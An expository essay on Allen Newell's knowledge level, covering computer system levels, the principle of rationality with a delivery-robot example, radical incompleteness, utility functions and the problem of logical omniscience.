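# Newell's knowledge level: describing AI systems by what they know and what they want

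## What problem was Newell addressing, and what is a level in a computer system?

The knowledge level is a way of describing a computer system by what it knows and what goals it has, leaving aside its program. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI), proposed it in *The Knowledge Level* (1980), his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Engineers could already describe the same machine as electrical circuits, as a device that shifts and combines bits, or as a program that reads and writes data. Newell argued that a further level of description sits above the program. At this level, the system is an agent with knowledge, goals and a body that can act, and an observer predicts its behaviour by assuming that it will use what it knows to get what it wants. Someone who expects a chess program to rescue a threatened queen is reasoning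 this way, usually without having seen its code.

Newell held that an account of intelligent behaviour needs both a description of what the system knows and wants and a lower-level description of its program. He had spent some twenty-five years working at the lower level and did not mean to replace the study of programs.

### Newell and the address

Newell (1927–1992) studied physics at Stanford, where he took every class offered by George Polya, a mathematician with a strong interest in problem solving. After a year of graduate mathematics at Princeton, he left for the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica, where he met Herbert Simon in 1952. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) traces his turn to AI to a Friday afternoon in November 1954, when he heard Oliver Selfridge talk about a program that recognised patterns. With Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw, Newell then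 built the Logic Theorist, which in August 1956 produced what Laird and Rosenbloom call the first mechanical proof of a theorem. He took his doctorate at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh (later part of Carnegie-Mellon University) and made his career there. He and Simon shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, in 1975. From 1983 until his death he worked mostly on Soar, a program design meant to support general intelligence.

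He gave the address at Stanford on 19 August 1980, at the association's first national conference. It was published more than once, which has caused confusion about its date. Carnegie-Mellon issued *The Knowledge Level* (1981) as a technical report in July, *AI Magazine* printed the address in its summer 1981 issue, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it in 1982. Later writers mostly cite the journal version, including Augusto (2021) in *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems*. Even Laird and Rosenbloom, who worked with Newell for years, give 1982 as the year of the speech.

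### Symbols, data structures and representations

In the address, Newell assumes a theory of symbols that he had worked out with Simon. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) defined a symbol as a physical pattern that can be a component of a larger pattern, which they called an expression or symbol structure. Programmers call such an arrangement in a computer's memory a data structure, for example a list of names or a table of distances between cities.

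A pattern counts as a symbol in Newell and Simon's sense only if it designates something, which means that a system holding the pattern can act on the thing designated or behave in ways that depend on it. A memory address is the plainest example, because a program that has the address can fetch what is stored there. When list processing was new, in the 1950s, colleagues kept asking Newell and Simon which list finally held the data, and found it odd to hear that the lists held only symbols designating other lists. A system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. This is how a machine runs a program stored in its own memory.

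A physical symbol system is a machine that holds a collection of expressions and has processes to create, modify, copy and destroy them, so that the collection changes over time. Newell and Simon added completeness requirements, including that a symbol may designate any expression and that there must be an expression for every process the machine can perform. General-purpose computers come close to meeting these requirements. Newell and Simon hypothesised that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" meant that anything with general intelligence, people included, would turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system; "sufficient" meant that people could organise any large enough symbol system to be intelligent. They presented this as an empirical claim that evidence could overturn. In *Physical symbol systems* (1980), Newell rated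 the idea as the most fundamental contribution of AI and computer science to the study of the mind so far.

By 1980 the word "representation" had a fairly exact meaning in AI. It covered the data structures that hold a problem, or facts about the world, together with the operations that read and write them. Newell added that a data structure represents something only because of how the rest of the system uses it. The number 1200 in memory may stand for a bank balance in one program and for noon in another. AI researchers had no comparable definition of "knowledge" and used the word loosely for whatever a representation has.

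### Three signs of confusion

Newell thought this arrangement had served the field reasonably well, and he offered three pieces of evidence that something was nonetheless wrong with it.

One problem Newell addressed was the near-magical role that researchers gave to representation. It was a cliché of the time that programs could search but could not invent their own representations, and that real intelligence lay in inventing them. Newell's example was the mutilated checkerboard. An ordinary board has 64 squares, and 32 dominoes can cover it exactly, with each domino covering two adjacent squares. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares that remain when two diagonally opposite corners are removed.

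A program that represents the task as a matter of laying down dominoes has to try arrangement after arrangement, and their number is so large that Newell and Simon, in the Turing lecture, asked for "heavenly patience". Colour makes the search unnecessary:

- Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.
- A domino always covers two adjacent squares, and adjacent squares differ in colour, so each domino covers one square of each.
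- Any 31 dominoes therefore cover 31 squares of each colour, and the board does not have 31 of each. No covering exists.

The board and the dominoes are the same in both treatments. Only the solver's representation of the problem differs, and this changes how much work it takes to reach the answer. Nobody had managed to state the task of finding the better representation so that a program could attempt it, and many concluded that the task required a new kind of intelligence. Newell objected that this made representation into a homunculus, a little man inside the machine who does the real thinking. He was partly correcting himself. He had written about the puzzle in 1965, and in the Turing lecture he and Simon had said they would rate highly any system that found the colour argument, though they also suspected that the search had merely moved from a space of possible coverings to a space of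 possible representations.

The quarrel over theorem proving was messier. In 1965 Alan Robinson published resolution, a method of proof for first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about objects and their properties. He designed it for machines, and it needs essentially one rule. From "it is raining or the road is dry" and "it is not raining or the match is off", the rule yields "the road is dry or the match is off". A program can apply the rule repeatedly to a store of statements without using any information about their subject. For a few years many researchers believed they had a general method for machine reasoning, and they extended it from logic to answering questions, planning robot movements and writing programs.

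The engine failed on hard problems, and Newell (1982) explained why in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*. It treated every statement in its store alike, and nobody could guide it on a particular problem, so the number of possible inferences exploded. Critics concluded that "uniform procedures will not work" and proposed putting knowledge into procedures, each of which would specify when it should be used. This reaction produced new programming languages such as Planner and Conniver, which Newell considered a real advance, while work on theorem proving nearly stopped. He thought the supporters of statements and the supporters of procedures were both wrong on the central point, since every computation needs some of each. Newell warned that he had been a partisan in parts of this history.

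In 1980, Newell was troubled that many people in AI had come to feel that logic itself was bad for the field because it was too static, too hard to control, and discredited by the failure of resolution. Resolution was only one procedure for drawing conclusions from statements in logic, so its failure did not settle whether logic was a good language for writing down what a system knows, or for analysing it. Newell wanted to keep logic for analysis in particular.

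Newell's remaining evidence was a survey of researchers in knowledge representation by Ron Brachman of Bolt Beranek and Newman and Brian Smith of MIT. They published the answers in 1980 as a special issue of the newsletter of SIGART, the ACM's special interest group on AI. By Newell's account, the questionnaire took well over an hour just to read. It drew eighty-odd replies, many on behalf of whole projects, which typically ran to about ten single-spaced pages. He found no consensus in them on any question of substance. One respondent wrote, "Standard practice in the representation of knowledge is the scandal of AI." Newell thought it was worse that the disagreements formed no pattern, since neither he nor the editors could find a few underlying issues by which to classify the respondents.

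This comes closest to data of his three exhibits, but its questions were obviously imprecise, as Newell partly conceded, and imprecise questions get varied answers. He denied that there was a crisis, and he allowed that the confusion might equally mean that the time was not ripe and that most people should work on something else. But he noticed that the arguments had all been about representation, with logic in a secondary role, and that hardly anyone had asked what knowledge was.

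### The ladder of levels

To answer that, Newell started from a fact his audience of computer scientists already knew, that a computer has several complete descriptions, each at a different level. The lowest is the device level, which describes electrons and magnetic domains. Above it is the circuit level, which describes currents and voltages, and then the logic level, which describes bits. Newell divided the logic level into a lower part, for logic circuits and single bits, and an upper part, the register-transfer level, for rows of bits. Next comes the program level, which he also called the symbol level. He drew the configuration level off to one side. It describes an installation as processors, memories and switches with quantities of data flowing between them.

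Newell defined a level by four things: a medium, which the system processes; components, which do the primitive processing; laws of composition, which govern how components combine into a system; and laws of behaviour, which determine how the system's behaviour follows from its components and structure. For the two levels that matter most to his argument, he specified these as follows.

| | Register-transfer level | Symbol level |
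|---|---|---|
| System | Digital system | Computer |
| Medium | Bit vectors (rows of bits) | Symbols and expressions |
| Components | Registers, functional units | Memories, operations |
| Laws of composition | Transfer paths | Designation, association |
| Laws of behaviour | Logical operations | Sequential interpretation |

A machine that adds 2 and 3 can be described at two levels. At the register-transfer level, two registers (small stores that each hold one row of bits) contain 0010 and 0011. Transfer paths connect them to a functional unit, the adder, which combines the rows by fixed logical operations and delivers 0101 to a third register. At the symbol level, memory holds an expression such as "plus 2 3", in which the first symbol designates an operation and the others designate numbers. The machine interprets the expression and moves on to the next one. Designation determines what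 gets connected with what at this level, as transfer paths do at the register-transfer level.

Each level has its own definition that mentions no other level, so programmers can work knowing almost nothing about logic circuits, and logic circuit designers can work knowing little about electricity. Each level can also be defined by how it reduces to the level below. Engineers can build every item in the right-hand column of the table from items in the left-hand column, and the register-transfer system that implements those items in a given machine is its architecture. Newell considered neither definition more fundamental, but held that both must exist and agree.

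For all their differences, he found four features common to the levels:

1. A specification of a system at a given level completely determines its behaviour at that level, once the starting state and the outside conditions are given.
2. The behaviour of the whole results from local effects, as each component takes in some of the medium and puts some out.
3. Variety of behaviour comes from variety of structure, since a small number of component types can go together in an immense number of ways.
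4. The medium consists of state-like properties of matter, which stay as they are until a component changes them.

He called these transparently obvious, but listed them because the level he was about to propose departs from the pattern in ways he admitted would stretch the notion of a level.

### Why a level is more than an abstraction

Newell held that only a few of the systems that can be described at one level can also be described at the level above. An electronic circuit picked at random, for example, generally cannot be described as a logic system. The voltages in a record player's amplifier vary continuously, and if someone calls the high ones 1 and the low ones 0, the resulting string of digits obeys no logical law. Newell therefore rejected the idea that moving up a level is just a matter of ignoring more detail, since one can do that with any physical object, for instance by considering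 its mass and ignoring its colour.

Whether a proposed level exists is therefore a question of fact. Newell pointed out that the existing levels are also technologies, because engineers can take a specification at any of them and build the system by routine means, within limits of time and cost. Nobody can create a new level between two old ones just by thinking it up. He concluded that the levels reflect the nature of the physical world and are not just a point of view.

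He qualified this account. The levels are approximations, and a fault at one level can affect those above it. When a memory chip fails, for example, the program does something that its code cannot explain. The highest and lowest levels are incomplete, and he conceded that the configuration level, which lacks a full set of behavioural laws, is close to a pure abstraction. A level also describes the machine without its surroundings. An aeroplane's onboard computer has a register-transfer description, but the aeroplane itself does not. Designers can work within this limit because they need to describe only what crosses the boundary between the machine and its surroundings, as signals, bits or symbols.

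Representation belongs to the symbol level, among the data structures and the processes that work on them, but knowledge has no place at any of these levels. Newell considered dropping the word "knowledge" and speaking only of data structures, interpreters and the models that logicians use. He decided against it because he believed knowledge to be a distinct notion with its own part in intelligence. He therefore still had to answer the question he had put to his audience: "What is it that a system has, when it has knowledge?"

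## How does a description by knowledge and goals predict what an agent does?

Newell's knowledge level hypothesis is that computer systems have a distinct level immediately above the symbol level. This level has knowledge as its medium and a law of behaviour that he called the principle of rationality. He regarded the hypothesis as a scientific claim, which could turn out to be anything from "dead wrong" to slightly off.

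Newell's examples came from ordinary talk. Someone waiting in a restaurant wonders why a friend has not arrived, since she knows where the place is and had said she would come. Someone else is sure that an acquaintance will fix the problem because he knows about cars. In both cases, the speaker predicts what the other person will do from what that person knows and wants, with no idea how their brain stores anything. The friend's absence is puzzling only because it breaks such a prediction. Newell thought that AI researchers already reasoned about their programs in the same way, and he expected his audience to say so. He wanted them to take the habit seriously, as evidence of a level whose parts and law one could write down.

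### The parts of an agent

The system at the knowledge level is an agent, and every agent has the same three parts.

One component of an agent is a physical body, through which the agent and its surroundings act on each other. Newell described the body as a set of actions for simplicity, though it can be any physical system. The knowledge-level description of a robot leaves out its motors and gears and includes only the agent's ability to start them.

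The agent also has a body of knowledge. This resembles a memory, because the agent retains what it knows and can add to it by acting. But it has no capacity limit, addresses or format, because how an agent encodes its knowledge belongs to the symbol level, so Newell preferred not to call it a memory.

Finally, the agent has a set of goals. A goal is also a body of knowledge, about a state of affairs in the environment, such as a parcel being in room 12. It differs from the agent's other knowledge only in that the agent tries to bring that state about. If one goal matters only as a means to another, that fact is part of the agent's knowledge, so the description needs no extra structure to link the two goals.

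### The principle of rationality

Newell's principle for predicting an agent's actions is that if the agent knows one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. He specified no mechanism for the selection, so the principle applies both to a program that searches through possibilities and to one that looks up the action in a table.

Physics has laws of this form, such as Fermat's principle, which states that light travelling between two points takes the path that needs the least time. The principle does not describe what happens to the light at each point on the way, but it is compatible with theories that do. Newell cited it to show that a global principle and a step-by-step causal account can both be true of one system. Unlike Fermat's principle, his own does not involve a minimum or maximum, so an agent can select an action that leads to its goal even when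 a better one is available.

The idea predates Newell's address. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian identify it with what philosophers call the practical syllogism, which is reasoning from a goal and a belief about the means to an action. They credit John McCarthy, another founder of AI, with bringing it into the field in 1958, and they judge that it was AI's theoretical foundation, if AI has had one. In their version, an agent *should* take any action that it believes is guaranteed to achieve a goal. Newell wrote that the agent *will* select the action, because he was stating a law of behaviour. An agent that violates their norm has made a mistake, but if an agent violates Newell's law, either the observer has credited it with the wrong knowledge or goals, or the description does not cover that part of its behaviour.

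"Select" has a technical sense here. To select an action is to put it into a set of candidates, which Newell called the selected set. The agent then performs one of the candidates that remain after every relevant principle has been applied. Since the main principle does not settle what happens when several actions serve one goal, or when the agent has several goals, he added two auxiliary principles:

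- **Equipotence of acceptable actions.** If the agent knows that two actions both lead to a goal, it selects both. As far as that goal is concerned, every way of reaching it is equally acceptable.
- **Preference of joint goal satisfaction.** If one goal gives one set of selected actions and a second goal gives another, the effective set is their intersection, as the version of the address that Newell published in *AI Magazine* states it. Reaching both goals is better than reaching either alone.

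### A worked example

Suppose that a delivery robot has two goals: to reach room 12 and to keep its battery above 20%. It can take route A, B or C. It knows that A and B lead to room 12, and that B and C keep the battery above 20%. The principles give:

- Selected for reaching room 12: {A, B}
- Selected for sparing the battery: {B, C}
- Effective set: {A, B} ∩ {B, C} = {B}

The robot takes route B. An observer can predict this without knowing whether the robot stores its map as a grid, a list of corridors or a set of logical formulas. The observer can also ignore the length of the routes, because the robot has no goal that concerns length.

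A small change in what the robot knows can change the prediction. If it also knew that A spares the battery, the two sets would be {A, B} and {A, B, C}, which intersect in {A, B}. The observer could then rule out route C but could not predict which of the other two the robot would take. Newell noted that general goals, such as minimising effort or cost, often settle such ties. If the robot also wanted to arrive within three minutes and knew that only A was fast enough, only A would be in all three sets. If instead C were the only route it knew to spare the battery, the original two goals would give {A, B} and {C}. These sets don't overlap, and the principles described so far don't determine what the robot does in that case.

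The prediction depends on what the robot knows, which may differ from what is true. A physical obstacle can prevent an action, but by Newell's rule it affects which action the agent selects only if the agent knows about it. Suppose a cleaner has locked a door on route B without the robot knowing. Someone who has seen the lock should still predict that the robot will set off along B and stop at the door. Newell used "knowledge" as AI researchers did, to mean what a system holds about the world, correct or not. He acknowledged that philosophers, who require knowledge to be true, would say that AI dealt only in beliefs.

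The robot believed that route B leads to room 12, but at the locked door it gets evidence that the route does not. In Newell's outline an agent's knowledge can grow, but he gave no rule for withdrawing any of it. Researchers on belief revision have since worked on this problem, and *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of that research, counts the knowledge level among the field's foundations. The survey distinguishes three operations. Expansion, the only one Newell's agent has, adds a belief and removes none. Contraction removes beliefs, and revision adds a belief while removing those that conflict with it.

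Almeida and Casals illustrate the difficulty with someone who believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. This person then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. They must give up at least one of the four beliefs, but the conflict alone does not determine which. Likewise, the robot might drop its belief about the route or distrust the sensor that reports a locked door. The principle of rationality cannot determine which the robot will do, since the principle takes the agent's knowledge as given.

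### Knowledge defined by its role

Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the agent's behaviour can be computed from the principle of rationality. Ascribing something to a system means crediting the system with it to explain or predict what the system does. The definition is functional because it identifies knowledge by what it does, without reference to a physical object with a particular shape or location.

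Newell admitted that this could look like a backward way to define knowledge. The principle is used to predict behaviour from knowledge and goals, while the definition works back from behaviour to the knowledge that would produce it. He compared the principle to an equation in which knowledge is the unknown. The equation *x* + 3 = 5 describes *x* only by its relation to other things, but that is enough to find *x*. For the robot, the unknown is a set of facts about routes that, together with its two goals, makes route B the one to take.

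If observers could choose any knowledge and goals they liked, they could explain every action after the event, and the definition would be empty. Newell relied on two constraints. Knowledge is about the agent's environment, which the observer can also inspect to some extent. Goals are internal but fairly stable, so the observer can infer them from earlier behaviour, and adult humans can sometimes state theirs. Once an observer has attributed goals and knowledge of the routes to the robot, further predictions follow. For instance, if someone tells the robot that its battery no longer matters, A should become as acceptable to it as B. Even with these constraints, several combinations of knowledge and goals may fit the same behaviour, and this problem becomes pressing with present AI systems.

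Knowledge in this sense is a potential for action, and much of it may never be used. Newell compared it to competence, the term the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced to avoid having to explain "knowledge of language". Newell found the same notion in how programmers talk. When they say a chess program cannot avoid a draw because it does not know about repeated positions, they mean that no amount of further processing with the program's current processes and data would produce the move that avoids the draw, so someone has to add the missing knowledge.

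### The observer and the agent

Newell explained how ascription works with a diagram of an observer and an agent. The observer ascribes to the agent a body of knowledge, K, and a set of goals, G. It can see, more or less directly, the agent's environment and the actions open to the agent. From all this and the principle of rationality, the observer predicts what the agent will do.

If the observer has ascribed K and G correctly, the agent behaves as if it had them. But it actually contains a symbol system, S, whose processes compute its actions. For the robot, S would be its program and stored data.

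The observer is also an agent and needs its own knowledge, which Newell labelled K′. K′ includes the agent's knowledge K and goals G, the fact that they belong to the agent, and what the agent is able to do. Like the agent, the observer contains only a symbol system, S′, which computes what the agent would do if it had K and G. Each therefore has knowledge only because its symbol system enables it to act as if it had that knowledge. The two can work together without either containing anything identifiable as the knowledge itself. Newell and the philosopher Daniel Dennett disagreed about whether this means the knowledge is in the agent or only in the observer's description.

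Newell argued that S′ need not contain a theory of how the agent thinks, because the observer can put itself in the agent's place. It adopts the agent's goals, looks at the environment they share, and works out what it would do itself, then treats the result as a prediction instead of acting on it. A person in the corridor can predict the robot's route by asking which way she would go if she had to reach room 12 on a low battery. She uses her own problem-solving ability, so she needs no model of the robot's software. For this reason, Newell thought that simulation made the knowledge level useful. It is also why people who have never heard of the theory describe one another in its terms.

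A description by knowledge and goals is also useful to engineers because they can say what a planned system should know and want, and predict from that what it should do, before they have decided how it will process anything.

Simulation has its own sources of error. The person who has seen the locked door has to leave it out of her reasoning, because the robot has not seen it. Newell recognised that changing viewpoint in this way is an achievement, and referred to the psychologist Jean Piaget's early work on egocentrism, the tendency to take one's own viewpoint for everyone's. An observer may also be less able than the agent. A weak chess player watching a strong program can see the whole board and knows that the program's goal is to win, but if she imagines what she would play in its place, she comes up with a weak player's move. She may rightly expect the program to win without being able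 to predict how.

### The chess position

Newell argued that knowledge of the world can't be found in S because no finite structure can capture it. The world is too rich, and agents can respond to it in too many ways. At every lower level, by contrast, one can point to the medium. Symbolic expressions correspond to rows of bits in a machine, and a bit corresponds to a range of voltages.

Newell's argument starts from the fact that knowledge guides action. If an agent can choose actions because of truths about the world, then a structure identical to its knowledge would have to contain every truth the agent could respond to.

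Newell used a chess position to show how many propositions an agent's knowledge can include. For a reasonably intelligent player who wants to win, they include whether the queen can take the pawn now, on the next move, if the bishop moves, or if the rook is ever taken, and whether there is a pin that would free the rook's attacker in time. Newell counted only propositions that could affect the player's choice of action, and he held that even this list is endless. One could picture the player's knowledge as a giant table in which each entry gives an action that leads to a goal in some state of the world. Because the table would be infinite, an agent can only produce entries as it needs them, and an intelligent agent produces the ones relevant to its task.

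Newell anticipated the objection that both the player and the chess position are finite. He answered that an observer who does not know how the player's mind or program works cannot set a limit in advance on the propositions the player will have available. The observer estimates what the player might know from what he could find out himself, and he cannot fix that in advance either.

Newell's answer does not establish his original claim. Chess has a finite number of possible positions, with a finite number of moves from each. Leaving aside the rules that depend on earlier moves, a table of the winning moves from every position would be too big for any computer to store, but it would still be finite. People can go on asking questions about a position forever, but only finitely many of them can affect the choice of move. Newell's answer is about what an observer can say, while his claim was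 about what a structure can hold. The chess example does support a more modest version of the claim, which Andrew Basden (2001) reaches in *The Knowledge Level – The First Twenty Years*, a reconstruction of the theory. In that version, one should treat the agent's knowledge as infinite because the observer cannot know beforehand which inferences the agent will make.

Arithmetic would have been a better example for Newell. The list of all sums of two whole numbers is infinite, so no memory could hold it, but a process following a few lines of program can generate any entry. Newell explained the chess position in a similar way, attributing the endless list to a process working on a given data structure. The argument therefore gives good reason to deny that knowledge is a stored list or any other structure that just sits in memory, but it does not show that knowledge is beyond a finite machine's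 data and processes taken together.

Russell and Subramanian give this distinction a mathematical form. They describe an agent by an agent function, which assigns an action to every possible sequence of percepts (the inputs the agent receives at successive moments). They distinguish this abstract function from the program that implements it. Because their model does not limit the length of the sequences, a table of the function would have infinitely many rows, although the program is finite. This table resembles Newell's infinite table, but it does not depend on what any observer can foresee.

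The two tables treat time differently. The agent function of Russell and Subramanian records what the agent does at each moment, including when it does nothing because it is still computing. Newell ignored the computing and assumed that the agent would do whatever processing leads to the correct choice. Russell and Subramanian point out that this assumption can hide how slow a program is. A chess program may be certain to find the right move eventually but take 10⁵⁰ times too long. In Newell's terms, that program, a champion and a beginner who has learnt the rules all know the right move equally well, because it follows from the rules and the position. An observer who reasoned this way would predict perfect play from everyone. Chess was therefore an awkward choice of example, because predictions from knowledge and goals alone often fail there. Newell accepted such failures because he regarded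 the knowledge level as an approximation.

Newell acknowledged in a footnote that agents with finite knowledge are possible, though they would be "extraordinarily limited". The delivery robot, as described above, is one of them. It has three routes and two goals, so a table with six entries could hold all its relevant knowledge. The table would grow if the robot also had to deal with other rooms, closed doors and people in its way.

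### Four departures from the lower levels

Newell pointed out that the knowledge level lacks four features that the lower levels of a computer share, and he called these differences surprises.

1. **The agent has no significant internal structure.** All agents have the same parts, and no laws govern how to build complex agents out of simpler ones. Differences in behaviour come from what an agent knows and wants and what its body can do, and not from the arrangement of components.
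2. **A global principle determines behaviour.** The principle of rationality connects the agent's knowledge and goals directly to its choice of action, without the local steps by which components produce the behaviour of a circuit or a program.
3. **The description may not determine what the agent does.** Even a complete account of what an agent knows and wants often leaves its next action open, and Newell called this radical incompleteness.
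4. **The medium is not a passive physical structure.** One can write a list of theorem names on a blackboard and find the same list in a computer's memory cells. Knowledge exists physically only in the working of a whole symbol system, so an observer has to imagine it as the result of processes that interpret the symbols.

Newell thought these differences stretched the notion of a level but did not invalidate it. The knowledge level has a system, a medium, components and a law of behaviour, and it can be defined without mentioning programs. The lack of composition laws is harder to justify, because his own definition of a level included them. He replied that their absence was essential, because the purpose of the description is to let an observer predict what an agent will do without knowing how it is built.

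Newell argued that computer levels are real because only some systems at one level qualify for the next. If so, some programs should have no knowledge-level description. He did tie knowledge to rationality, and found it unclear in what sense a system that is not rational could have any knowledge. But he also wrote that the knowledge level is useful for predicting and understanding all computer programs. If every program qualifies, the knowledge level looks more like the optional kind of abstraction that he had contrasted with true levels. He did not discuss this difficulty, but the best answer available to him is a remark he made near the end of the address, that systems are rational to the extent that they approximate a knowledge-level description. On that view, having a knowledge level is a matter of degree, which depends on how much of a system's behaviour its knowledge and goals can account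 for.

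## How much behaviour does such a description leave open?

The delivery robot took route B because no other route that it knew would both reach room 12 and keep its battery above 20%. Suppose it now learns that a locked door blocks B. Of the remaining routes, only A leads to room 12 and only C spares the battery:

- Selected for reaching room 12: {A}
- Selected for sparing the battery: {C}
- Effective set: {A} ∩ {C} = ∅, the empty set

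Each goal gives the robot a reason to take some route, but no route serves both. An observer who knows everything the robot knows and wants may still be unable to predict where it will go.

Newell described several ways of extending the principle of rationality to cover such cases. The observer might assume that the robot prefers one goal to the other. If the battery goal ranks higher, the robot takes C. The robot may also be uncertain what an action will lead to. For this, Newell mentioned two rules from decision theory, choosing the action with the highest expected value or choosing the one whose worst outcome is least bad.

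These two remedies can lead to different predictions. Suppose that reaching room 12 on a low battery is worth 6 to the robot, taking C and saving the battery is worth 4, and a failed trip along A, which drains the battery, is worth 0. The robot thinks there is a 90% chance that A is open. The expected value of A is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4, so a robot that maximises expected value takes A. A cautious robot takes C, because the trip along A could fail. The observer therefore also has to find out which rule the robot follows.

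Newell thought that game theorists and economists had explored this approach well, and that it would never produce a principle that always determines the action. He added that there may be no state of knowledge that would settle the choice, so the agent's ignorance is not always the reason the choice is left open.

### The lady or the tiger

To make this point, Newell retold Frank Stockton's short story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A king catches his daughter's lover and sends him to the arena, where he must open one of two identical doors. One door hides a tiger, and the other hides a lady whom he will marry if he opens it. The night before, the princess finds out which door is which, and that the lady is her chief rival in beauty. In the arena she nods slightly towards one of the doors, and her lover goes straight to it. Stockton ends by asking whether she sent him to the lady or to the tiger.

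The lover's action is easy to predict from his knowledge and goals. He wants to live, and he believes that the princess knows what is behind each door and wants to save him, so he will open the door she indicates, even if he is wrong to trust her. The princess knows more about the doors than he does, but readers cannot predict which one she will indicate, because she wants him alive and does not want him to marry her rival, and neither door gives her both.

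Newell concluded that a model containing everything the princess knew would still not determine her choice. He did not consider this a fault in the model, because an agent's goals may conflict and there may be no higher principle to reconcile them. He wrote that "the dilemma belongs to the princess", and not to the scientist. She did choose, but her knowledge and goals may not be enough to describe how. That might take a description of the processes in her mind, at the symbol level.

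Newell called the incompleteness radical because whole ranges of behaviour, not just a few odd cases, may be impossible to describe at the knowledge level. The story is good evidence that knowledge and goals can leave a choice open, but it doesn't show how often this happens, and Newell gave no estimate.

### The argument over utility functions

A decision theorist would say that Newell's description of the princess omits how much she wants each outcome. A utility function supplies this by assigning a number to every possible outcome. The agent then takes the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

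EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

P(*o* | *a*) is the agent's own estimate of the probability that action *a* will lead to outcome *o*. U(*o*) is the utility of that outcome, and the sum covers all outcomes. If the princess assigns a utility of 3 to her lover marrying her rival and 1 to his death, she sends him to the lady. Unless actions tie, the probabilities and utilities now determine the agent's choice.

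Newell rejected this repair in a footnote. He granted that theorists can construct formal systems of this kind that appear to have the right properties. But he thought they did so by attributing to the agent a complete set of preferences over all combinations of circumstances, including gambles, which directly determine every choice. In his view, this "actually abandons the enterprise", because knowledge of the environment no longer connects the agent's actions with its goals.

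Russell and Subramanian's summary of decision theory contains an answer to this footnote, though they were not replying to it. The agent calculates its expectations from its own beliefs, so its knowledge still affects the choice through P, while U covers what it wants. When the robot thought A had a 90% chance of being open, A was worth 5.4 and it chose A over C. If someone tells it that A is open only half the time, A is worth 3 and it chooses C, even though its preferences are the same. An observer who had worked out the robot's three numbers from earlier trips could have predicted the change.

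Newell's objection is strong only against utilities assigned after the choice. If an observer waits for the princess to nod and then picks utilities that fit, they merely redescribe the nod. Utilities inferred from her earlier choices could predict it, and Newell himself accepted earlier behaviour as evidence of an agent's goals. Whether every agent has such utilities is a harder question. Decision theory assumes that an agent can rank any two outcomes, but the princess may have had no ranking of these two until she nodded.

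### Knowing everything that follows

In the cases so far, the description gives no prediction, but in others it gives a definite but false one. Newell used "radical incompleteness" for both, which may be one reason Basden (2001) calls the concept confusing in *The Knowledge Level – A Philosophical Enrichment for the Next Twenty Years*. He restates it as the need to add some symbol-level description to predict behaviour.

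The theory makes false predictions because it ascribes too much knowledge. Newell's rule is to credit an agent with everything that anyone could infer from the logical statements it holds, taken together, which is called their logical closure. Philosophers call the resulting difficulty the problem of logical omniscience. As Parikh (2007) points out in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, someone who knows the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for whole-number arithmetic, would under this rule know every theorem that follows from them. Anyone who knew how to multiply would know that 8,051 is 83 × 97. It would also be hard to explain how people learn anything from a proof, since they would know its conclusion as soon as they knew its premises.

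Contradictions make matters worse, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. If the robot has stored both that the door on B is open and that it is not, its logical closure includes both the statement that every route leads to room 12 and the statement that none does. Newell recognised this problem and noted that, in general, no finite amount of effort is enough to detect or remove a contradiction. He mentioned two responses, developing new logics or treating a logic as an approximation of limited scope inside a larger system.

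The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka had encountered the problem of omniscience in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the foundational text of the logic of knowledge according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*. In the approach that grew out of his book, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every possible world compatible with what the agent knows, where a possible world is a complete way things might be. Suppose the agent knows P and knows that P implies Q. Both are true in all of those worlds, so Q is too, which means that the agent knows Q and that the definition guarantees closure.

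Hintikka's formal rules describe an ideal reasoner, who knows everything that follows from what he knows. Hintikka did not believe that real people reason this well. He offered the rules as a test of whether a set of claims is "defensible". A person who claims to know the axioms but denies a theorem may be sincere, but he can't maintain that position once someone shows him the proof. Newell credited Hintikka with insisting that a real person can know P, and know that P implies Q, without knowing Q.

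In *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, Jago (2006) argues that two of Hintikka's responses to the problem fail. He also argues that a proposal by the logician Max Cresswell, once amended, reduces to a model in which knowledge consists of sentences. In Newell's terms, that would be a step down towards the symbol level, because it would matter which sentences an agent holds as well as what follows from them.

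Newell kept the closure but gave up the claim that it is exact. He agreed that it is a poor guide to whether someone remembers a telephone number she has just looked up, or what she can prove from unfamiliar axioms after studying them briefly. But it works well for predicting that she can find her own bedroom, or that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of figures. When it fails, he said, the observer can turn to the symbol level, where AI researchers had spent twenty-five years working out how a system searches for an answer.

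### Explicit and implicit belief

Hintikka had also mentioned, without favouring it, a reading on which his formulas describe what follows from an agent's knowledge and not the knowledge itself. The AI researcher Hector Levesque built on that reading in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984), which gave explicit and implicit belief separate operators in one logic. An agent's explicit beliefs are the comparatively few that it actually holds, and its implicit beliefs include everything that follows from them. Omniscience is harmless for implicit belief, because implicitly believing a theorem means only that the theorem follows from one's explicit beliefs.

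Levesque defined explicit belief using situations instead of possible worlds. A situation can be incomplete, leaving a statement neither true nor false, and it can be inconsistent, supporting both a statement and its denial. An agent can therefore explicitly believe both P and "P implies Q" without explicitly believing Q. It can also hold contradictory beliefs without believing everything. Some inferences remain automatic. For example, an agent that explicitly believes "P and Q" also explicitly believes P.

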